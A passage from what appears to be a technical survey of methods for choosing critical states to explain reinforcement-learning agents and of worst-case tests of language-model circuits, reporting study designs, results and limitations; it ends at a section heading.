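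A wrong action had a strong effect, significantly lowering people's trust and willingness to deploy the policy compared with the correct set, and making them more likely to think it needed help. Neither a missing critical state nor a superfluous one significantly changed any of these ratings. People who saw such sets took control somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also took over in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy handle similar ones.

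In the main study, 60 participants compared two driving policies. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640 steps. Many of the crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The less trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle. Each participant saw both policies through either their ten critical states, a selection of random states, or a one-minute recording.

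Across seven critical traffic situations, people who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Trust ratings also favored the better policy, but the difference was significant only on a question about whether people agreed with a policy's choice of critical states.

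The critical-states group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust. That is reasonable for the better policy, but reluctance to take control from the worse one is a risk, because that policy fails in at least two of the seven situations.

### Highlights from Pac-Man

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), a similar method from the same year, uses short clips, which give viewers more context than single states. It runs an agent through 50 simulated games, scores each state by its Q-value spread, and keeps a running list of the five highest-scoring states, each in a clip of 40 time steps. It leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap. A second version adds variety by comparing each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replacing that one if the new state scores higher.

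Amir and Amir tested summaries of three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play for them, earning a small bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips of the agent's opening moves, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when the 400-episode agent faced the 2,000-episode one. Clips of opening moves were especially misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took early risks that looked like mistakes.

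A second experiment, with 48 people, found that both versions beat random clips. The more varied version also helped people tell the two weakest agents apart. But people's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison, they were as confident with random clips as with highlights, although they were right less often with the random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

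### Dangers the agent has not learned

Because the agent's own values or action probabilities select the states, both methods can leave out exactly the dangers that matter most. Huang and colleagues describe the issue with two sets, $C_h$ for the states that a human expert considers critical and $C_\pi$ for those the policy does. Any state the robot meets then falls into one of three cases:

| State | What the viewer should do |
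|---|---|
| Not in $C_h$ | Leave the robot alone, since its choice hardly matters |
| In both $C_h$ and $C_\pi$ | Trust the robot, having seen and approved what it does there |
| In $C_h$ but not in $C_\pi$ | Take control at once |

Their example of the last case is a car that does not rate stopping for a red light as critical. If its action values for stopping and driving on are about equal, the red light gets a low score and stays out of the summary. The passenger might see ten sensible decisions about pedestrians and braking cars. She would have to notice that none involves a red light and infer that the car doesn't treat red lights as important.

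That conclusion is hard to draw from ten states, because a situation can be missing for harmless reasons. The car may have met no red light during the recorded drive, or the red light may have shared a cluster with a state that scored higher. Huang and colleagues say their method's main drawback is that viewers have to infer from a few examples what else the robot rates as critical. In their Pong study, a missing state had little effect on trust, which suggests that people are bad at this.

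Amir and Amir also acknowledge that low-quality agents may not recognize the states that people find important. In their first experiment, viewers significantly preferred highlights to other clips only for the best agent. One explanation they offer is that the less trained agents had less accurate action values and so selected worse clips. If so, the summaries are least reliable for poorly trained agents, which most need checking. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, but this would help only if at least one of the agents had learned to recognize the danger.

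Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested critical states where the agent was likely to fail. Their agent had learned to reach a goal from one of four connected rooms, and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten recordings that started in the familiar room. They then had to pick the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Those who had seen random recordings were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen the ten states with the lowest entropy were right 14.6% of the time. Presumably participants had watched the agent succeed and so chose the video in which it succeeded.

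Another group saw recordings that started at random reachable spots on the map, after a scripted guide had steered the agent there and handed back control. They were right 36.4% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups but barely better than guessing, and each group had only ten people. In a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, participants did about equally well with all three kinds of recording. The first result still matters for state selection because none of the critical-state recordings entered the room used in the test, and changing the weights on recorded states can't make up for missing ones.

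An agent can also miss a danger because it lacks the information to recognize it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with agents trained in simulators that leave out features of the real world. If a car's sensors register black ice and wet asphalt identically, the agent assigns the same action values to both, so no formula applied to those values can single out the ice. The paper's method trains a model to predict which simulator states are likely to hide a blind spot. The feedback for this training comes from an outside source, which either demonstrates the right behaviour or corrects the agent's. Corrections are more informative, because an action that differs from the demonstration may still be acceptable.

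### Where two agents disagree

A second agent can supply some of the missing judgment. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) addresses a different problem. Separate summaries of two good agents can look the same, because both agents may rate the same moments as critical and handle them identically while differing in many other states. The paper's DISAGREEMENTS method runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two differ, it lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records where it goes, and then returns it to the point where they split. The agents later swap roles, and viewers see the diverging paths together.

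The method finds far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so it has to rank them. Action values at the split are a poor basis for this. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, each rating the other's choice as bad, and both may end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir instead score a disagreement by comparing the states the two agents reach:

$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the last states on the two paths, and $V$ is the sum of the two agents' estimates of a state's value, after they are put on a common scale. Suppose one agent rates a safe final state at 0.9 and a dangerous one at 0.1, while the other has not learned about the danger and rates both at 0.9. The totals are 1.8 and 1.0, so the disagreement scores 0.8. It would score 1.6 if both agents rated the dangerous state at 0.1, and zero if both rated it at 0.9.

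In the first study, 74 people judged three agents playing Frogger, a game of crossing a busy road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent with limited perception of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with less training averaged 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS. Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog leaping between logs.

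A second study asked 45 people which of two highway drivers more strongly preferred something, such as speed or distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one pairing, mainly because the clips HIGHLIGHTS selected of one agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane. In both studies, HIGHLIGHTS ranked states by the action gap instead of the Q-value spread used in its original version, so the comparison doesn't show how DISAGREEMENTS would compare with the original.

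### Large value differences with little to show

A large difference in action values doesn't always lead to a visible difference in behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows what an agent did beside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action once and then followed its policy for the next few steps. When the researchers selected states by differences in action values, the agent tended to return to its original path straight after the second-best action, so the two videos were almost identical. They note that this depends on the domain. The delivery robot, for example, can't undo a fall down the stairs as easily as a car can change back to its lane.

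The action values in such states may be correct. The difference between them measures how much value the agent loses from a single lapse, as with the cake-eating agent, not how much its later course will change. Amitai and colleagues therefore selected states by the difference in value between the last states of the two videos. This finds clearer contrasts, but the score leaves out rewards and penalties along the way, so a damaging detour scores zero if the agent ends up in the same state it would have reached without it.

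In two studies, with 115 and 49 participants after exclusions, people judged which of several rewards mattered more to a driving agent: changing lanes, driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Some saw COViz, some a chart that divided the agent's expected reward among these goals, and some both:

| Average share of correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips alone | 31% | not tested |
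| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and chart | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. But in the second study, where everyone saw all three explanations, 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked COViz first, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one.

*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ran into a different problem with the Q-value spread when ranking whole episodes by the average importance of their states. The LunarLander episodes came from throughout an agent's training and included both good and bad ones. The five with the highest average spread all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, with an average reward of 117. Presumably one bad command could crash a hovering craft at any time, which keeps its spread high though it gets no closer to landing. The paper's new metric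 multiplies the spread by an estimate of closeness to the goal, which is the value of the current state divided by the value of the final one. With this metric, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. In Acrobot, where an agent swings a jointed arm upwards, the improvement was about one step, from 70.0 to 68.8.

F and colleagues also took the best of the top-ranked episodes and forced a different action at each of its states in turn. Every deviation made the outcome worse. Some deviations improved the outcome of the episode selected by spread alone.

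These experiments test an importance score by the quality of the episodes it selects, but they don't test whether those episodes help people understand the agent. A score also does well by finding the agent's best behaviour, while someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to see its worst. As long as values are positive, the new factor gives less weight to states from which the agent expects little reward. Both factors still come from the agent's own values, so the score doesn't reveal a danger the agent has not learned. F and colleagues add that the ranking is less informative when every episode comes from a fully trained agent, because the episodes are nearly equal in quality. Anyone checking an agent just before deployment is likely to have only such episodes.

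### States chosen by a fixed score or by the viewer

An evaluator can select states by results instead of relying on the agent's values. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat did this in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the program offered a replacement policy that agreed well with the corrections so far. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Depending on their group, they saw the board they had just given feedback on, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and got the new policy automatically.

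The choice of board mattered most when the update lowered the agent's average score over 18 boards. In that case, 72.7% of people who saw the largest difference chose correctly, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for recognizing improvements on that board, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%, but it could hide a decline on other boards. All groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

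The score came from a fixed formula that added 4 points for a blue ball and subtracted 3 for entering lava, for example. If one policy walks into lava and the other avoids it, their scores differ even if the first policy has never learned that lava is bad. But if both walk into it, the penalties cancel and the board may never be shown. The method also needs a formula that captures what matters. In this study the same formula selected the boards and determined the correct answers, so we can't tell from the results what happens when the formula is wrong.

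*D'BEAST* (2026) also starts from failures. It explains a driving agent by the last decision at which the agent would have acted differently from a policy that fails.

People can also choose the situations themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets a user request clips by how they start and end, such as a car that begins in the top lane behind another vehicle and finishes in the bottom lane. A passenger worried about red lights could search for them directly, but only if she thought to do so, an expert had defined "red light" as a search term, and the agent had met one in the recorded runs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point to an earlier study in which HIGHLIGHTS users formed better first hypotheses than ASQ-IT users, who gained an advantage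 only after repeated checking. Highlights may therefore help users find questions that a search can then answer.

Rachum and colleagues propose a more demanding test for all these methods, but have published only its design. An AI coding agent would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and try to repair the fault. The method's score would be the performance the coding agent recovers with the explanation minus what it recovers without one. One planned fault clips the rewards during training, as Qian and co-workers did for their Atari agents, so it would also distort any choice of clips to show people that is based on Q-value spread. The researchers predict that at least one explanation method will make a repair worse by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause.

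## Measuring how much a wrong action costs

The Q-value spread and similar scores depend on an agent's own estimates of what would follow a different action, and those estimates can be wrong. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) tests one such score by making game-playing agents act at random for a few steps and measuring how much reward they lose. This tests an importance score, not an explanation, but anyone who weights fidelity by the score needs to know how far to trust it.

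### What a few random actions cost

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in return if the agent takes $n$ random actions in a row and then goes back to its policy:

$$c(t, n) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{policy throughout}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid n \text{ random actions from step } t, \text{ then policy}]$$

Here $R$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. Every action is equally likely to be drawn, including the one the agent would have chosen. For $n = 1$ and an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, true criticality is the best-minus-mean weight from the first section, computed from measured returns instead of the agent's estimates. Larger values of $n$ cover longer runs of random actions.

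The researchers estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the agent up to step $t$ and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent play on for $h$ steps and add up its discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take $n$ random actions, return control to the agent, and add up the reward over the same $h$ steps.
4. Repeat step 3 at least ten times, until the average drop is accurate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence.

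They used a discount factor of 0.99 and set $h$ to 459, because rewards after that point make up only about 1% of the discounted total if rewards arrive at a steady rate.

The procedure needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. If the simulator cannot save its state but is deterministic, the evaluator can replay the episode from the start. If it can save its state but is random, the evaluator also has to repeat step 2. The method doesn't work when the environment is random and its state cannot be saved, as with a robot on a real street.

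This measurement is also too slow to use while an agent is running. Measuring 1,000 moments for each of four agents took about a week on a desktop computer. For live use, Grushin and colleagues relied on a proxy criticality, a score that can be computed quickly from the agent's current observation. For agents trained with APE-X, an algorithm that learns action values, they used the Q-value spread. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities, they used the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability, much as VIPER does.

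The researchers use the measurements to convert this score into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a tolerance $\zeta$ chosen by the user. For each proxy value and each number of random actions $n$, they find the loss that 95% of similar moments stay below. If the tolerance is 1, and this bound is 0.8 for four random actions and 1.3 for eight, the margin is four. Once the table of bounds exists, looking up a margin is almost instantaneous.

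### How well the quick score did

The four agents played two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. In Beamrider, the A3C agent's proxy score generally rose with the measured loss. A single random action caused little loss unless the score was above 5, while 16 in a row caused a noticeable loss even at a score of 1. However, there were many false alarms, and even at the highest scores, up to four random actions often caused almost no loss.

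The score was less reliable in Pong. For the A3C agent, the measured loss after four random actions did not rise steadily with the score, and the network seemed to underestimate the importance of moments with scores between 4 and 8. This agent won nearly every point, so excellent play does not guarantee good importance scores. For the APE-X agent, 16 random actions often led to a larger loss than 32. After some of the shorter runs of random actions, the agent lost a second point even though it was choosing its own actions again. A safety margin therefore requires the loss to stay within the tolerance for every smaller number of random actions as well.

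Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship between the score and the measured loss as noisy and weak, but the bounds worked well on 200 moments kept aside for testing. Between 93% and 100% of the measured losses stayed below a bound meant to cover 95% of them, depending on the agent and the number of random actions. The margins are cautious, because a score that misses many critical moments produces small margins even where the agent is safe. The tables also leave out the 5% of measured moments with the highest scores, where the data were too sparse.

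Which moments are tested matters as much as how their importance is measured. Earlier tests of importance scores disturbed the agent only at the moments with the highest scores and checked whether its reward fell. Such tests can reveal false alarms but cannot detect critical states with low scores. Grushin and colleagues picked half of their moments at random and spread the other half evenly across the range of scores to find both kinds of error.

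### The losses that the score missed

The best-known result comes from 100 episodes of Beamrider for each agent. With a tolerance of 1, the average safety margins were:

| Moment | APE-X agent | A3C agent |
|---|---|---|
| All time steps | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Four steps before the ship is destroyed | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Two steps before | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| One step before | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Margins shrink before a loss, but the APE-X agent's margin is hardly below its usual level four steps beforehand. The last two steps of an Atari game take a fraction of a second, which leaves a person little time to intervene.

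For the A3C agent, 47% of losses came just after a moment whose proxy score was among the top 5%. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22%. Both figures are well above the 5% expected from picking moments at random, but most of each agent's losses still came after lower-scoring moments. The paper's abstract omits the APE-X result and infers from the A3C result that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. This would require a supervisor who can still save the ship at the last moment, which the experiment did not test.

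Some of these misses follow from the definition of true criticality. When the agent's action destroys the ship, a random action would hardly do worse, so true criticality is low at the moment that matters most. Grushin and colleagues argue that the proxy score can still be high, because the agent has learned from similar situations that it handles well. But if the agent has never learned about a danger, both measures can miss it. Comparing the agent with an optimal policy would solve the problem in principle, but finding an optimal policy is usually impractical.

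### Random, worst-case and actual errors

Random actions are only one way to represent a mistake. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an earlier two-page account of the method, explains that the researchers did not use the action the agent rates worst because the agent's ratings may be wrong. That action may be harmless, and the test would then understate the danger.

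They also reject the variance of the outcomes as a measure. If one action earns 100 and 20 others each earn −100, replacing the best action with a random one lowers the earnings by about 190 on average. If the earnings of the 21 actions are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, the average loss is only 100, but the variance is about twice as high.

The kind of error an evaluator assumes can reverse the order of states. Suppose the delivery robot has 11 possible directions in each of three places. At the stairs, ten directions are worth 10 each and one is worth −100. At a narrow door, one direction is worth 10 and the other ten are worth −10 each. At a charging station, one is worth 10 and the other ten are worth 5 each. A surrogate policy chooses a safe direction at the stairs, but not the one the robot chooses. It chooses the right direction at the door and a wrong one at the charging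 station.

| Place | Average cost of one random action | Cost of the worst action | Cost of the surrogate's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| Door | 18.2 | 20 | 0 |
| Charging station | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |

The door matters most if errors are random, because almost every alternative action there is bad. The stairs rank first when states are judged by their worst case, since one alternative action there is disastrous. Only the charging station matters for this particular surrogate.

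When evaluating a surrogate, the wrong action to test is the one it predicts, and the test would be needed only in states where the surrogate and the agent disagree. Step 3 of the procedure could reload the saved state, take the predicted action once, and then return control to the agent. The drop in return would be a direct measurement of the prediction's regret, rather than a calculation from the agent's action values. The drop in return from a random or worst-case action is still useful for choosing which states to examine, and for explanations that don't predict a specific action, such as video clips.

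### Small errors in the worst direction

A surrogate for a robot arm will rarely send the arm in a completely wrong direction, but its movements will often be slightly off. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure the most damaging error of this kind. Their method, SCRIM, scores the states in human or scripted demonstrations from which a robot learns by imitation. It keeps the trained robot policy fixed and trains a second network, the adversary, to make the robot fail by adding a small disturbance to each action. A third network, the critic, learns how likely failure is after any given action. The ideal score is

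$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \bar{Q}(s, a + \delta) - \bar{Q}(s, a)$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action, $\delta$ is a disturbance no larger than $\epsilon$ in any direction of movement, and $\bar{Q}$ is higher when failure is more likely. In practice, the adversary's choice stands in for the maximum.

The limit on size rules out extreme actions, such as swerving on a motorway, that can make the Q-value spread high in every state. But the limit has to suit the task. In a cube-stacking task, random disturbances of up to 0.005 at every step reduced a policy's success rate from 72% to 24%, and disturbances of up to 0.02 reduced it to zero, so every state looks critical with a limit that large.

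In a task where a robot had to pick up a hammer, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, before it touched anything. Two scores based on action values, including best-minus-mean, missed this phase.

Ciftci and colleagues also tested directly whether errors matter in high-scoring states. In four simulated tasks, they disturbed the robot only at its highest-scoring steps, which made up 5% to 30% of the total, depending on the task. Disturbances chosen by an adversary at these steps lowered the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 points when the adversary acted at randomly chosen steps. Random noise within the same size limit, applied at the high-scoring steps, lowered it by at most 3 points. An evaluator who tried only small random errors would have concluded that these states hardly mattered.

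Their theoretical argument for the score resembles weighted fidelity. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert, $\pi$ the policy that imitates it, and $J$ the return of each. Then, apart from small remainder terms,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_E}\left[C_\epsilon(s)\, \lVert \pi(s) - \pi_E(s) \rVert^2\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the imitator's squared error, weighted by criticality and averaged over the states the expert visits. If the expert is an agent and the imitator is its surrogate, this is the plain squared error used for continuous actions, with a weight added.

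The inequality assumes that action values vary smoothly and that the expert's action is the best one in its neighbourhood. It also uses the imitator's action values, so $C_\epsilon$ measures how much harm an error does when the surrogate stays in control afterwards. That suits a surrogate meant to replace the agent, but to judge one meant to explain the agent, we need to know how much harm the error does when the agent acts afterwards. Ciftci and colleagues treat the result as motivation for SCRIM, not as a guarantee about the trained score.

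They used the scores to train new robot policies, giving critical states more weight. Average success over the four tasks was 48.5% without weights, 61.5% with these weights, and 46.0% with best-minus-mean weights. Success did not improve on peg insertion, where the original policy was already accurate in critical states. Similarly, weights change a fidelity score only if the explanation is more or less accurate in high-weight states than in others.

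### Removing and restoring many decisions

Testing one lapse at a time can miss how decisions combine over an episode. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to decide, at every step, whether to let the agent act or substitute a random action. This network learns to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the total reward close to the agent's usual level. The states in which it leaves the agent in control count as critical. The method needs a simulator but not access to the agent's action values.

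Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games in two ways. First, they checked that the randomising had little effect on the reward, which changed by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. Second, they replaced the agent's actions with random ones throughout the most important stretch of each episode. Randomising the stretches chosen by StateMask changed the final result more than randomising those chosen by three other scores, including best-minus-mean.

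Cheng and colleagues call the second test's result a fidelity score, but it rates a ranking of states and doesn't test whether an explanation predicts the agent's actions. Like the earlier tests that Grushin and colleagues criticise, the second test disturbs only highly ranked states. The first test partly makes up for this, since randomising the action in a critical state by mistake should lower the reward. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cancel out. If random actions gain reward in one state and lose the same amount in another, the total doesn't change and StateMask may treat both states as unimportant.

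Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace the agent's action with a simple default, usually repeating the previous action, instead of a random one. They run many episodes, each with the default in a different random selection of states, and record whether the agent still earns enough reward. They then rank the states using formulas that software engineers use to find faulty lines of code. A state ranks highly if episodes tend to succeed when the agent makes its own decision there and fail when it does not. The ranking depends on the choice of default. When the default is to repeat the previous action, turns in a grid maze rank above straight stretches.

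To test the ranking, the researchers begin with a policy that uses the default everywhere, then restore the agent's decisions in growing groups, from the highest-ranked state down. In Pong, restoring 21% of the states was enough to recover 90% of the original reward, while a random ranking required 79%. Those states accounted for 42% of the policy's time steps. In six of the 23 Atari games, the restored policies never recovered 90% of the reward. Pouget and colleagues attribute such failures to test runs that never reached many of the relevant states. A state that no run reaches is automatically ranked lowest, so the ranking can also miss a critical state this way.

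They suggest that the ranking could show where an approximation of a neural network must be most accurate, but they did not test this. Their CartPole results are a reason not to score an explanation only on the top-ranked states. A good policy and a poor one chose the same action in 80% of the top tenth of states, and most of the difference between them was further down the ranking. An explanation that matched the good policy in all of those top states would also match the poor one in 80% of them, so its score would be weak evidence of which policy it describes.

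### When there are no action values

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models mostly learn by imitation and usually have no action values from which to compute a weight. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the importance of each state by sampling 32 possible movements from the model and measuring how widely the samples vary in its internal representation. The samples tend to be similar while the arm moves through open space and more varied just before a grasp.

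To check the score, the researchers saved 500 states from a simulated kitchen and tried the sampled movements from each state. After each movement, they let the model continue and estimated its chance of success. They defined a state's real importance as the best sample's success rate minus the average over all samples. The rank correlation between this importance and the disagreement score was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is good for a score that needs no simulator after this check, but the score still ranks many states in the wrong order.

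Park and colleagues used the scores to train a verifier, a small network that picks the most promising of several sampled movements. With one robot model, this verifier raised the success rate in the simulated kitchen to 54.7%, compared with 50.6% for a verifier trained with equal weights.

DIVER treats variation in an agent's choices as a sign of importance, whereas Huang and colleagues used low entropy. The difference may come from how the agents learn. Huang and colleagues' agents were rewarded for acting randomly, but imitation learning offers no such reward, so variation in an imitating agent's choices may reflect uncertainty at a difficult moment. An evaluator who weights states by uncertainty therefore needs to know how the agent was trained, or the less important states may get more weight.

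Park and colleagues' measure of importance also covers only movements that the model is likely to make. If a car brakes for a red light in all 32 samples, disagreement is close to zero, and so is the benefit of choosing among the samples. Giving that state low importance is reasonable when training a verifier. But a surrogate might predict that the car drives through the light, and if states are weighted by disagreement, that serious error would barely affect the surrogate's score.

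### Risk on a separate scale

All the measures so far depend on the agent's reward or its success at a task, so they can overlook damage that neither one counts. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, keep safety separate. For a trained agent whose policy they leave unchanged, they use one critic to estimate future reward and train another to estimate the future cost of safety violations:

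$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c(s_{t'}, a_{t'})\right]$$

Here $c$ is a cost that the designer defines, such as a penalty for hitting a wall, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a separate discount factor. Because the risk critic learns from recorded costs, it can rate an action as dangerous even if the agent's own action values do not. It still needs examples of violations, and it cannot detect a harm that the designer left out of $c$.

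Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action there exceeds a threshold. The agent is in danger in these states, but they are not always the states where a different action would be dangerous. For example, a robot steering safely past an obstacle may have low estimated risk even though a different action could make it crash. An evaluator could weight a surrogate's errors by the estimated risk of the predicted action minus that of the agent's action. This would be a harm weight, since the designer sets its scale independently of the agent's reward.

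Unlike the other methods in this section, xSRL also produces an explanation and scores it. The explanation is a graph that groups similar states and shows what the agent does in each group, along with the average estimated reward and risk. In a navigation task, the graph predicted 63.4% of one agent's actions, but only 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. For three attacked agents with extra safety measures, it predicted between 32% and 34%. The error in the graph's risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8% across the five cases, although the paper's introduction describes it as less than 33.5%.

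The scores for predicted actions are plain averages over about 2,000 time steps, so a wrong prediction in open space counts as much as one beside an obstacle. The risk critic could have distinguished these errors, because it gives an estimate for each step.

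## Explanations of language models checked on their worst inputs

A weighted score is an average, so it can look good even if the explanation fails badly on a few inputs. Some researchers therefore also report the largest mismatches they can find, mostly for circuits in language models, where the input text corresponds to an agent's state. These models complete sentences or lines of code and are not agents, but the studies do test explanations, unlike most of the work on importance scores.

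### How researchers test a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process it at each word. Each component passes its output to later ones. A circuit for a task is a subset of these components and their connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as how similar its behaviour is to the model's, averaged over the task's inputs.

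A circuit cannot run by itself, because its components need inputs from the rest of the network. The evaluator has to supply substitutes, which can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from one other prompt, the donor. With a donor, the test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and save what every component produces.
2. Run the model on the test prompt, but use the saved values for every connection outside the circuit.
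3. Compare the prediction with the intact model's prediction for the same prompt.

If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the choice of donor should make little difference.

Three published circuits have become standard test cases. The indirect-object circuit, in the small language model GPT-2, predicts the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The greater-than circuit, in the same model, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

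### The worst of a million pairs

The most direct worst-case test of these circuits comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each task they drew 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 donors and tried every combination, a million pairs in all. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the next word, $M(t)$, and the circuit's, $C(t)$:

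$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly, and it has no upper limit. If the model is almost certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%. At 14.64, the probability is below one in two million.

| Circuit | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum found |
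|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst prompt for the indirect-object circuit looks ordinary. Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's first choice is "them" and its third is "Daniel", a name from the donor.

In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift is a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are normally inactive but become active when a romantic object appears. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the highest percentiles, but also on some other objects and combinations of object and place. The other four of the ten worst pairs, including the very worst, involve a basketball. In all ten, the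 right answer is a woman's name and the donor contains only names usually given to men, so the names could explain these failures equally well. The test set has only eight objects, so it doesn't test how the circuit handles others.

Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs share a donor that has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", although the function in the test prompt has no such parameter. The word must have reached the output through connections outside the circuit. The researchers could not statistically confirm any general pattern in this circuit's failures.

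The greater-than circuit does better on its worst inputs, since its first choice matches the model's even in its ten worst pairs. These pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, with a donor whose year ends in 01. For 1694, only the endings 95 to 99 are allowed, while the donor allows 02 to 99. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed endings in each case, a circuit that copied the donor's probabilities would have a divergence of ln(98/5), or about 3.0. This explains much, but not all, of the maximum of 5.31.

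Even this circuit failed a test by Shi and colleagues, as did the other two. Their test counts how often the circuit does better at the task than the model and how often it does worse. If the two are equivalent, these counts should be about equal. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit can fail it by being slightly but consistently worse.

### What the averages already showed

The million pairs are weaker evidence for worst-case testing than they first appear, because the averages were already poor. A mean divergence of 5.15 is enough to show a problem with a circuit, without checking the 99.9th percentile.

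The averages were poor partly because the experiment combined prompts and donors more freely than the original studies had. In the original indirect-object tests, the donor had the same place and object as the test prompt, and only the names differed. The researchers argue that the freer pairing is justified because the published account of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or object, and neither does the task. The experiment is a fair test of the published account, but it is harder than the tests the circuit was built to pass.

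They also repeated the experiment with a million pairs matched as in the original studies:

| Circuit, matched pairs | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The results in the paper's appendix make the better case for checking the worst inputs, because there a low average hides large errors. The indirect-object circuit's mean divergence is now only 0.59, but its worst is 15 times the mean, compared with less than three times before. In one of the bad cases, Jacob gives a necklace, the model correctly predicts "Stephen", and the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob", the giver.

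None of the errors would hurt anyone. A divergence is the same size whether the wrong word is a name in a story or a dose in a prescription, so a worst-case score finds the largest mismatch, which may not be the most harmful one. The researchers say the danger to safety-critical uses is speculative.

### How many samples a percentile needs

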